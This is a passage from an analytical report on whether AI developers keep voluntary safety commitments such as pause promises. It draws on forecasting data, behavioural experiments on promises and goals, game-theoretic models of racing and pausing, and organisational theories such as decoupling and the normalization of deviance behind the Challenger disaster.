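Most companies can cut emissions gradually with equipment that already exists. A target for new technology also depends on a forecast of when the technology will work. Even forecasts for familiar technology have a poor record. In a 2002 paper, Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, and two colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the railways cost 45 percent more on average.

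Weapon programmes are closer to the technology-forcing targets of the earlier sections. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) includes 75 major programmes. Forty-three had delivered a first usable version, after an average of 11 years. Another 17 had not yet delivered one and were expected to take a little over 12 years. The other 15 had no delivery date or a secret one.

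These figures show how long programmes took, not how late they were. A programme that planned on 11 years and took 11 was on time. Official delays understate lateness, because many programmes have not updated their delivery dates. Among the 32 programmes that GAO examined most closely, only two had postponed delivery by more than a year since the last report, compared with six the year before, which suggests that programmes had become more punctual. But eight others had postponed tests or production decisions that must come before delivery without changing the delivery date, and six more were working out a new date and had none to report. The first Columbia-class submarine is at least 18 months behind its contract, yet the official date for having a usable submarine has moved by only six months.

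The average for finished programmes also leaves out those that never finish. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had ended, or was about to end, three programmes: an armoured vehicle after more than seven years in development, a frigate after more than five, and a control system for navigation satellites after more than 13. GAO attributes many of the delays to immature technology. Between 2018 and 2025, 40 programmes entered a fast track intended to take five years, and 18 of them started with technology that was not ready.

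### Reference-class forecasting

Planners usually forecast by listing the tasks in a project and adding up the time each should take. This leaves out problems they haven't thought of. People also tend to be too optimistic about their own work, a bias known as the planning fallacy. Reference-class forecasting instead bases the forecast on what happened to similar projects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea, and Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for public works.

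Suppose a bus company plans to build a charging depot in 20 months. It finds ten similar depots and divides the time each one took by the time its builders had planned, which gives, in order: 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0. Only two of the ten finished on time, so the company has roughly a 20 percent chance of finishing in 20 months. The midpoint of the list is 1.35, which gives an even chance of finishing within 27 months. To announce a date it has an 80 percent chance of meeting, the company would use the eighth figure, 1.8, and announce 36 months. Its planners may think their depot is simpler than the others, but that is a weak reason to expect a faster build, because the builders of the other ten probably thought the same about theirs.

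The company may still prefer to announce 20 months, because a tight deadline can make people work faster. The announcement is then a target rather than a forecast, and the company should not be surprised to miss it. This becomes a problem when other people plan around the announced date, or when the company promises to retire its diesel buses that day whether or not the depot is open.

The Pentagon made a promise of this kind in its 2008 policy on cluster munitions, which gave the military ten and a half years to replace its old weapons. If every replacement programme had started the day Gates signed the policy and had taken GAO's average of 11 years, the new weapons would have arrived about six months late. GAO's average includes aircraft carriers and submarines, and an artillery shell should be quicker to develop. But the Pentagon did not begin some of the replacement programmes until 2018.

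### Using these rates in another industry

An AI developer's safety framework could belong to several reference classes. It resembles a voluntary emissions target, and 61 percent of companies with such targets reported meeting them. It also resembles an industry code without penalties, such as Responsible Care, whose members did no better on pollution than non-members. The parts that require better tests or safeguards resemble the development of a new weapon, which takes longer than its developers expect. A forecast of whether the developer will meet its commitments depends heavily on which class one uses, and too few AI commitments have run to their end to show which class fits best.

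The 61 percent figure is especially weak evidence about whether AI developers would keep a pause commitment. A company can work towards an emissions target for years and make up for a bad year, but a developer may have to carry out a pause all at once.

The difference between companies that report and companies that go silent is more likely to carry over to AI developers. In the emissions data, 12 percent of the companies that reported an outcome had failed, while an estimated 63 percent of the silent ones would have, about five times the rate. The cause is probably that companies know how they are doing and prefer to publish good news, and the same is true of AI developers, though the exact ratio may be peculiar to emissions. A developer that stops mentioning a commitment should therefore worry outsiders more than one that admits to being behind.

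The Responsible Care comparison will be difficult to repeat for AI. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when a few companies dominate an industry, nearly all of them tend to adopt a code at about the same time, which leaves few non-adopters to compare them with. Most leading AI developers published their frameworks within about two years of one another.

An average can also be the wrong measure. If one company in ten misses its emissions target, the others still deliver most of the cut, but if one AI developer in ten releases a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, the restraint of the other nine does not undo the harm. If each of the twelve developers with a framework independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping a particular promise, the chance that all twelve kept it would be about 28 percent (0.9^12). In practice the decisions are linked, because a developer that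 breaks its promise pressures its rivals to do the same. This makes it somewhat more likely that all twelve keep the promise, but also more likely that several break it together.

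## Experiments on forecasts, promises and sanctions

Experimenters assign participants to conditions, which avoids the self-selection that made Responsible Care hard to judge. They have studied how people set dates, report results, keep promises and react when a leader backs down. Most participants were students with very little at stake.

### Setting a date

People tend to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they know that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 Canadian psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The students' best estimates averaged 34 days, but they took an average of 55 or 56. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave when told to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could.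 The averages exclude four students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

People who propose large public projects sometimes give optimistic dates on purpose to win approval, but the students had no approval to win. In a second study, about everyday tasks, the researchers told some of the students that they would check the predictions, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. An organisation can therefore announce an unrealistic date in good faith, although this doesn't show that any particular organisation did.

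In a third study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71 percent of their thoughts were about plans for the work, 3 percent were about possible obstacles and 1 percent were about past problems. Buehler and colleagues then tested whether reminding people of the past would help. They asked 123 students to complete a one-hour computer tutorial within one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group only made a prediction. Another first described how early or late they had finished similar assignments. A third also worked out when they would finish this assignment if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen.

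| | Prediction only | Recalled the past | Recalled the past and applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 5.5 days | 5.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Actual time | 6.8 days | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average error in either direction | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past made almost no difference. Students remembered that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, then predicted that they would finish several days early this time. Buehler and colleagues think people explain their delays in ways that make those delays seem irrelevant to the next task. For example, an academic who got nothing done last weekend blames a visit from the in-laws and expects to do better this weekend because they are away. Students who finished the tutorial late did tend to blame causes that were temporary and specific to that tutorial.

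The third group's predictions were right on average but individually no more accurate than anyone else's. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of students who were still too optimistic. Reference-class forecasting has the same limit, since it can correct the average of many forecasts without showing which project will be late.

When other students predicted how long members of the first group would take, they overestimated by 1.7 days, while the members themselves had underestimated by 1.3 days. Someone who has to rely on a date may prefer an overestimate.

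In the study of everyday tasks, 81 percent of students with a deadline set by someone else met it, but only 39 percent finished by the date they had predicted. Students given one week for the hour-long tutorial finished it after 4.3 days on average, while those given two weeks finished after 9.1 days. If a regulator extends a deadline, companies may therefore start later as well as finish later, at least where the delay comes from procrastination rather than immature technology.

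The basic finding has held up well. *Backward planning*, a later paper on time estimates, lists studies that found it in personal, academic and work tasks. Buehler and colleagues also cite research from 1970 in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul power station equipment.

### Reporting a near miss

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested how a goal affects people's reports of their own results. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many words as they could from a new set of seven letters. The researchers told one group to do its best. A second group had a goal of nine words a round, the 90th percentile in an earlier trial. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they reached it.

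The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and recorded whether they had made nine valid words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets, without names, into separate sealed boxes. But the researchers had given each student a unique set of letters in an extra round, which let them match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning who had written them.

| | Do your best | Goal | Goal and $2 |
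|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Rounds with nine valid words | 12% | 13% | 24% |
| Rounds in which students claimed nine | 14% | 18% | 33% |
| Students who overstated at least once | 11% | 23% | 30% |
| Overstated after making exactly eight words | 4 of 27 cases | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

In both groups with a goal, students reported a success rate more than a third higher than the true one. Carelessness can't explain this, because careless students would have understated their results as often as they overstated them. Overstatement was somewhat more common when money was at stake, but the difference between the two groups with goals could have been chance. Some students apparently overstated their results just because they wanted to have reached the goal. Students were also much more likely to claim success after a narrow miss than after a bad one.

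Most students reported honestly, even in the paid group. The dishonest ones could have taken the money without anyone noticing, but only one student kept a dollar that did not match the claims on the answer sheet. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a false report helps people justify taking the reward.

A review of nearly 400 studies found that specific, difficult goals usually improve performance, so these findings don't mean that organisations should stop setting them. The students with goals in this experiment did not make significantly more words, but they had only one minute, which leaves little room for extra effort. There is less evidence on whether goals lead to dishonesty. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* (Welsh and Ordonez, 2014) reports laboratory evidence that a series of high goals wears down people's self-control and so leads to cheating. A later paper,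 *Motivated to disengage*, still calls the literature "nascent".

*Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) describes a well-known case in which leaders in the Veterans Health Administration, the government agency that runs hospitals for former American soldiers, created a fake waiting list that met a demanding target for waiting times. Schweitzer and colleagues expect less cheating where other people can see the results. If the pattern holds for AI developers, a model they report as scoring just below a danger threshold deserves more outside checking than one far below it.

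### Why people keep promises

People keep many of the promises they make in laboratory experiments, even though these promises usually have no legal force. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied this with pairs of participants in California who did not know each other's identity. Player A can stay out, in which case both get $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die. A then gets $12, or nothing if the die shows a one. An A who gets nothing therefore can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a one.

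When nobody could send messages, 44 percent of the Bs chose to roll, compared with 67 percent when each B could first write to A. The share of pairs in which A trusted and B rolled rose from 20 to 50 percent. Charness and Dufwenberg then made trusting less attractive by raising the payment for staying out to $7. Messages still raised the share of Bs who rolled, from 25 to 49 percent. Messages from A to B did not help. Across the two versions in which B could write, 79 percent of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of the others. This comparison exaggerates the effect of promising, because Bs who meant to roll anyway had more reason to promise it.

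Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting others down. Suppose B thinks A puts the chance of a roll at *p*. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so A expects 10*p* dollars and is disappointed by that amount if B doesn't roll. Let *g* be how much each dollar of A's disappointment bothers B, measured in dollars. Refusing to roll gains B $4, so B rolls if 10*gp* is more than 4. If B thinks A expects a roll with probability 0.4, only a B with *g* above 1 will roll. If a promise raises that probability to 0.8, any B with *g* above 0.5 will. The Bs who rolled did believe that A expected more of them than the Bs who didn't roll believed. But people who intend to cooperate may simply assume that others can tell, so the decision may cause the belief rather than result from it.

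In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates. He had 192 German students play a similar game in which pairs exchanged messages before learning who would decide about the die. In half the pairs, he then gave the decider a new partner. Deciders knew about the switch and could read what somebody else had promised the new partner. The partners did not know, so they expected just as much as partners who had not been switched. The deciders' guesses about these expectations confirm that the deciders understood this.

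Among deciders who had promised to roll, 73 percent did so for the person they had promised, but only 54 percent did so for a new partner who had received the same promise from someone else. The switch should have made no difference if people mainly want to avoid disappointing others. Deciders who had promised nothing and kept their partner rolled 52 percent of the time, so another person's promise apparently had no effect.

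Later studies confirm that promises matter, but the reason is less settled. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the Californian experiment under a double-blind procedure, so even the experimenters did not know who did what. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so a wish to impress the experimenters does not explain why participants kept their promises. *Trust and Promises over Time* lists several more studies in which promises increased cooperation. Ismayilov tested promises that never reached the other player and so could not have raised anyone's expectations. Among participants whose messages were not delivered, 39 percent of those who had made a promise were trustworthy, compared with 11 percent of those who had not. This favours Vanberg's explanation, although people who write promises may be more trustworthy to begin with.

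The two explanations have different consequences for a published commitment. If people keep promises because others expect them to, an organisation can make a promise easier to break by gradually lowering those expectations, for example by calling a firm deadline "aspirational". If people keep promises because they care about their own word, lowering expectations won't help them, but the promise will bind their successors much less. American landmine policy fits the second explanation, since each new president felt free to replace a rule that he had not made. The parallel is loose, because a president, unlike Vanberg's students, inherits obligations with the office.

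### Agreements with and without sanctions

A promise among several rivals is harder to keep than one between two people, because each rival may suspect that the others are cheating. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner studied such agreements in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, a title that alludes to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are mere words. The 1992 version reports experiments in which small groups of students shared a resource that, like a fishery, paid everyone less as the group used more of it. Each student could earn more by taking more, but if they all did, they lost most of the gain.

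Some groups could talk before each round but not punish anyone. In others, members could not talk, but any member could pay a fee to fine another. A third set could talk once and then use fines. Groups that talked repeatedly did far better than groups that could do neither, even though nothing enforced their agreements. Fines alone helped little, because members fined one another so much that the fees and fines used up the benefit. The groups that did best talked once, agreed on how much each member should take, and chose to have fines.

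Unenforced agreements were therefore not worthless, contrary to Hobbes, but they were fragile when the group could talk only once. Ostrom and her colleagues point to fishers, irrigators and herders who have organised themselves in the same way, watching one another and punishing those who break the rules. American nuclear operators also watch one another.

AI developers would find this harder than the students did. The students could see after every round how much the group had taken, but a developer can't easily tell whether a rival has started a training run it promised to postpone. The students also played many rounds, so a group could recover from one person's cheating. If one developer gains a decisive lead by breaking an agreement, the others may have no later chance to respond.

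### Public disapproval of leaders who back down

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the support that a leader loses at home by making a public threat and then backing down. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) measured this loss with experiments inside American opinion surveys. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another, and the US president either stays out from the start or threatens to use force and then does nothing. The United States does not fight in either case, so a difference in approval must come from the empty threat. Respondents disapproved more of the president when he made an empty threat, and their disapproval grew with how far he had escalated before backing down. The effect was strongest among politically active people, who have the most influence on policy.

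Part of that disapproval may come from people who dislike war and object to the threat itself, whether or not the leader follows through. *Two Types of Audience Costs?* describes an experiment in which audiences penalised leaders both for threatening force and for failing to follow through. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, adds that Tomz did not compare the support a president loses by backing down with the support lost by going to war. The second loss might be larger. A company deciding whether to drop a promise makes a similar comparison, and a small loss of reputation won't stop it if keeping the promise would mean losing the market.

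Evidence from real crises is less favourable to the theory. Researchers who searched the historical record found that audience costs were seldom a factor, and found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished its leader for not carrying out a threat. Citizens also have to learn what happened. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006) models how they learn it from political opponents, who have their own motives, and from the press, which can be inaccurate or biased. Experimenters tell survey respondents about the broken promise, but newspaper readers would have learned of very few of the missed emissions targets.

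*Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), by Jack Levy and three colleagues, compared a president who threatens to intervene in a war and doesn't with one who promises to stay out and then goes in. The second case is closer to a broken pause commitment, because the president breaks a promise to refrain, as a developer would if it kept training a model it had promised to pause. Both presidents lost support, but the one who had promised to stay out lost less. Citing new information as the reason for the change reduced disapproval, and differences in how people treated such information explain part of the gap between the two presidents.

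Survey respondents usually can't check such information, so they may forgive leaders who say they backed out because they learned something new, even when that isn't true. That is a reason to look closely at the explanation Anthropic published for its 2026 revision.

### From students to boards and ministries

Of these findings, the planning fallacy probably applies best to large organisations. It appears in professional engineers as well as students, and Buehler and colleagues note that groups often reach more extreme judgments than individuals, so a board may be more optimistic than its members. Large organisations can afford analysts to collect data on past projects, but they may not use the data, since students who recalled their past delays didn't take them into account until the researchers made them do so.

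The promise experiments are less reassuring about companies than the percentages suggest. Vanberg's students could gain €4 by breaking a promise, but he paid them for only one of eight rounds, so each promise they kept cost them about 50 cents on average. Even so, more than a quarter of those who faced the person they had promised broke the promise. A developer that pauses could lose billions of dollars. Its directors may also think that their duty to shareholders outweighs a promise to the public, and most of them will not have made that promise personally.

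Companies have one reason to keep promises that the students lacked. Vanberg let no two students meet more than once, while a company deals with the same regulators, customers and staff for years and can lose their trust. How much this matters depends on whether those people notice a broken promise and can respond. Voters can remove a president, but most people who would be harmed by an unsafe AI model have no vote on the developer's board, and the shareholders who do may prefer that it break a promise that costs them money.

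## Theory: when a sincere promise stops being worth keeping

An organisation can make a promise in good faith and later find that it does better by breaking it, even if its aims are the same and nothing unforeseen has happened. In the 1970s, economists explained how this can happen. Sociologists have described other ways conduct can drift from a promise without anyone deciding to break it.

### Time inconsistency

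A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere. But suppose they build on the plain anyway, and a levee costing $60 million would prevent $100 million of damage. The government would then be better off building the levee. People can foresee this, so they build on the plain despite the announcement, and the government ends up paying for the levee.

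Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) uses this example (the dollar figures are invented) to show that a policymaker who always does what is best at the time can get a worse result than one who can't change course. Patents pose a similar problem. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could make it. The problem arises when people act now on what they expect the policymaker to do later.

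The problem can arise without bad motives. Kydland and Prescott say that policymakers aren't "stupid or evil" but still need rules. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society whose households all want the same things. Kydland and Prescott won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2004, partly for this work.

An AI developer that publishes a pause commitment is in a similar position. Legislators may hold off on a law, cautious researchers may join the company, and customers may trust it more. The developer gets any such benefits before a model reaches the threshold, but bears the burden of pausing only afterwards. By then, its only remaining reasons to pause are to prevent harm and to avoid the consequences of breaking its word.

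### Binding oneself

One solution is to give up the ability to change course. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) shows how a house buyer can gain by doing this. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000, and the seller, knowing this, holds out for more. The buyer then makes a public, enforceable bet with a third person under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

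Companies benefit from similar restrictions. Schelling notes that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued. Without it, they would struggle to borrow money.

The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the third person won't cancel it, since the seller could offer that person a small sum to release the buyer. A company that can amend its own safety framework is in a weaker position, like a buyer who has made the bet with himself. Kydland and Prescott suggest simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass rules for taxes and the money supply that take effect only after two years. A developer could similarly promise to wait a year before weakening its framework, but it would also have to make that promise hard to amend.

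### A model of promise-keeping

Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. It will learn the cost of pausing, *c*, only when a model crosses that threshold. Let *v* be the value the developer itself puts on the result of pausing, and *p* the penalty for breaking the promise, which includes fines, lost customers and staff who resign in protest. The developer keeps its promise if *c* is no more than *v* + *p*.

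Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the value is 20, and the penalty is 10. The developer then pauses whenever the cost is 30 or less, so it keeps 30 percent of such promises. It would have paused 20 percent of the time without a promise, because it cares about the result. The table shows what happens if the penalty rises to 40, or if competition doubles the range of costs.

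| | Costs from 0 to 100 | Costs from 0 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 | 30% | 15% |
| Penalty of 40 | 60% | 30% |

Doubling the range of costs cancels the benefit of quadrupling the penalty. Competition can also reduce the value of pausing, since a pause prevents less harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. If this value falls from 20 to 5 in the top right-hand case, the developer keeps only 7.5 percent of its promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that when one developer weakens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to do the same.

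The numbers are invented, and real costs are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If most pauses would cost a developer little and a few would ruin it, a modest penalty would be enough to make it go through with most of them. The developer could then build a long record of kept promises, but outsiders could infer little from that record about whether it would pause when doing so would be ruinous.

The developer can sincerely make a promise that it will keep only 30 percent of the time, because it may underestimate the cost of pausing, as students underestimate how long their theses will take. If it believes that pausing could cost at most 40, it expects to keep the promise 75 percent of the time.

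### Why insincere developers promise too

Suppose announcing the promise brings benefits worth 15, which the developer keeps whatever it does later. The sincere developer values the result at 20, while an insincere one doesn't value it at all. The penalty is 10 and costs run from 0 to 100.

The insincere developer pauses only if the cost is 10 or less. That happens 10 percent of the time, at an average cost of 5. The other 90 percent of the time it takes the penalty of 10. On average, then, it loses 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 by promising, which is less than the 15 it gets for announcing.

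Even without the promise, the sincere developer would pause at any cost up to 20. The promise makes it also pause at costs between 20 and 30, where it loses 5 on average. In the remaining 70 percent of cases it incurs the penalty. The promise therefore lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 + 7 = 7.5. Both kinds of developer gain by announcing, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement which kind made it.

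| Penalty | Average cost of promising, sincere | Average cost of promising, insincere | Who promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 9.5 | Both |
| 20 | 14 | 18 | Only the sincere developer |
| 40 | 24 | 32 | Neither |

With a penalty of 20, the announcement becomes informative, because only the sincere developer would make it. That developer would keep the promise 40 percent of the time. With a penalty of 40, it would keep a promise 60 percent of the time if it made one, but neither developer would. Governments that punish companies for breaking voluntary promises may therefore get fewer promises, or vaguer ones. A law can require every large developer to publish a framework, but the developer still chooses much of the wording.

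### Two developers

Whether a developer wants to keep its promise also depends on what its rivals do. In the tables below, developers A and B each choose to pause or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

The first table is an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to pause if the other does.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

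If B pauses, A gets 4 by pausing and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. A should therefore pause only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pause. If each developer doubts that the other will pause, both race and end up worse off than if both had paused. A promise to pause if the other does can solve this problem, even without a penalty for breaking it, because neither has a reason to break it once it trusts the other.

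The second table is a prisoner's dilemma. The only difference is that a developer now gets 6 instead of 3 if it races while the other pauses, perhaps because it captures the whole market.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Each would like the other to believe its promise and would then break it. Schelling describes a game with this structure and concludes that both players need to be able to make enforceable promises. Suppose a court fines a developer 3 if it races while the other pauses. That cuts its payoff from 6 to 3, which turns the second table into the first. The fine makes a conditional promise worth keeping, though the developers still have to trust each other enough to begin.

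Repetition can partly replace a fine. A developer that cheats gains 2 now but loses 2 in every later round if the other developer responds by racing in all of them. Cheating then brings no expected net gain if there is always at least an even chance of another round. Schelling suggests creating rounds by dividing a large exchange into small ones. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does can take turns giving small amounts, so that neither ever risks much. Developers could similarly agree on several short pauses before attempting a long one.

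In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when companies would slow down without outside enforcement. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies race if this risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, as in the assurance game.

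Their formula also shows when two equally capable companies would profit from slowing down together. Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year if both race, and safety research moves at half their top speed, so that profits grow by 10 percent if they keep pace with it. If the risk is constant once they get ahead, both companies do better by racing for ever unless the chance of disaster is above about 10 percent a year. At 5 percent neither company would want a pacing agreement, although everyone else might. (The model counts only lost profits. Companies that also cared about the harm to other people would slow down sooner.)

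Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide new capabilities until it releases a product can build a large lead before its rival responds. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. Such statements could help a great deal if the developers are playing an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the others do, but in a prisoner's dilemma a developer that intended to cheat would also have good reason to make them.

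Even a pause that everyone observes may become harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how growing computing power affects such agreements. It estimates that the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a mutual pause to 5.7 months after two years of compliance. Inspections that are frequent enough in the first year may therefore be too infrequent by the third.

### The case for flexibility

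Breaking a promise is sometimes right. The developer in the model values a pause at 20. Suppose its total value to everyone, including the developer, is 70. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever it costs less than 70, and a penalty of 50 for breaking the promise would make the developer pause in exactly those cases. A penalty of 80 would make it pause even at a cost of 95, which is more than the pause is worth to everyone combined. But if a pause would prevent a catastrophe, its value could exceed any likely cost, and a very large penalty would be justified.

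Nobody knows these values when the developer makes its promise. Its danger test may turn out to measure the wrong skill, or a new safeguard may make the pause unnecessary. A rigid promise would then require an expensive step that protects nobody.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example of a promise whose feasibility nobody can judge in advance. Proposals to slow AI development tend to promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of the delay. Whether a company can stay within both limits depends on how much protection a given amount of safety research provides. In the paper's model, it must provide at least 57 percent as much as the author's central estimate. If it provides less, the company must break one of the two promises, even if it made both sincerely.

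### What an escape clause costs

An escape clause can allow for such surprises. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommended one that releases a developer if a rival races ahead, which makes the promise conditional. This does no harm in the assurance game, which requires only a conditional promise.

In the earlier example, neither developer was willing to promise when the penalty was 40. An escape clause can change this if outsiders can check the cost of pausing. With a clause that releases the developer when pausing would cost more than 60, the promise costs the sincere developer only 8 on average, because the developer no longer pays a penalty in those cases. The promise still costs the insincere developer 16 on average, which is more than the 15 it would gain by announcing. So only the sincere developer promises, and it pauses 60 percent of the time.

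If only the developer knows the cost, the clause is worthless, because either kind of developer can claim that the cost is above 60 and escape the penalty. The sincere developer pauses 20 percent of the time, as it would have without promising, and the insincere one never pauses.

The wording of an escape clause therefore matters. Schelling warned that visible loopholes make a commitment less credible and advised leaving as little as possible to judgement when the time comes. That can mean choosing a somewhat arbitrary condition because outsiders can observe it. In the version of xAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the company said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Since xAI decides what is unjustifiable and promises only that it may act, an outsider could hardly ever show that it had broken its word.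 A condition such as "if another company releases a model that scores higher on this test" is much easier to check, though it might excuse the developer in some cases where pausing would still be right.

### Decoupling

In all these models, somebody weighs the pros and cons of keeping the promise and then decides. In *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977), by contrast, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that schools, hospitals and companies adopt many of their rules and departments because other people expect a respectable organisation to have them. These general rules often don't suit the work, and rules from different sources can conflict. Enforcing them strictly would disrupt the work and expose the conflicts, so the organisation publicly keeps the rules and lets its staff work out the details informally.

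Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. One sign is that an organisation stops measuring results. Hospitals, they write, treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Inspections become ceremonies. People inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith and avoid looking too closely. These people need not be lying, and committed staff may work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

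In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum describes how such structures become more firmly established as more organisations adopt them. Organisations in the same industry can therefore look alike on paper while differing greatly in practice. If the same is true of AI developers, similar safety frameworks are no evidence that they take similar precautions.

Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that an organisation facing incompatible demands can satisfy some people with what it says and others with what it does. A strong public promise may then make action less likely, because it has already satisfied the people who were demanding action.

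Decoupling should be most common where outsiders can't judge the results. Meyer and Rowan contrast schools with carmakers, whose customers and regulators can inspect each car. Differences in how easily outsiders can check the results may be one reason AI companies have done better on watermarks than on the security of model weights.

### Structural secrecy

Leaders may also be wrong about whether their organisation is following its rules. A chapter by the sociologist Diane Vaughan in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes how this happened twice in the American space shuttle programme.

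Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. By design, these seals were not supposed to sustain any damage, but engineers found some after the second flight. They analysed it, concluded that the seals had a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, and each approval became a precedent for the next. In January 1986 engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53°F. Managers overruled them and NASA launched *Challenger* at 36°F. It broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

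Vaughan chose the case because she thought it involved misconduct, but the records showed that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers and managers had gradually redefined what counted as acceptable, a process she calls the normalization of deviance.

NASA's four-level review was supposed to catch such errors. But the senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, so they approved the engineers' conclusions. Vaughan uses "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can hide the seriousness of a problem from people who could intervene, even if no one conceals anything. The night before the launch, managers also reversed the usual burden of proof by asking worried engineers to show that flying was unsafe.

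After the first shuttle accident, an inquiry recommended a safety office with direct authority over all NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office, but safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after years of treating damage from falling foam as routine. According to Vaughan's chapter for NASA, budget cuts and schedule pressure had undone many of the earlier reforms.

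An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose its framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 on a test. One model scores 52, but the testers find faults in two of the questions, so the company releases it without the safeguards and nothing goes wrong. The next model scores 55, and the testers make similar allowances. Each time, the directors receive a one-page report that the model passed. After several releases, the company is no longer keeping its promise, though nobody decided to break it.

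### Telling the explanations apart

If outsiders knew when a company's costs, conduct and published text had changed, they could often tell which explanation fits.

| | Time inconsistency | Decoupling | Structural secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When conduct departs from the promise | When keeping it becomes expensive | From the start | Gradually, through exceptions that seem safe |
| What leaders know | They choose to break the promise | They avoid finding out | They believe that the company is keeping it |
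| What happens to the text | The company weakens or withdraws it | It stays impressive | It stays the same while staff reinterpret it |
| What should help most | Bigger penalties and slower amendment | Outside measurement of conduct | Reviewers with their own data and budget |

The American cluster munitions policy fits the first column, since the Pentagon withdrew its promise when the demanding part was about to take effect. Responsible Care looks more like decoupling, because its members adopted a code but cut their pollution no faster than other companies.

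Bigger penalties make it less attractive to break a promise deliberately. But in a decoupled organisation, they may only produce better documents, unless someone measures what the organisation does. Under structural secrecy, leaders don't know they are risking a penalty, and the threat of one could make staff more reluctant to report problems to them.

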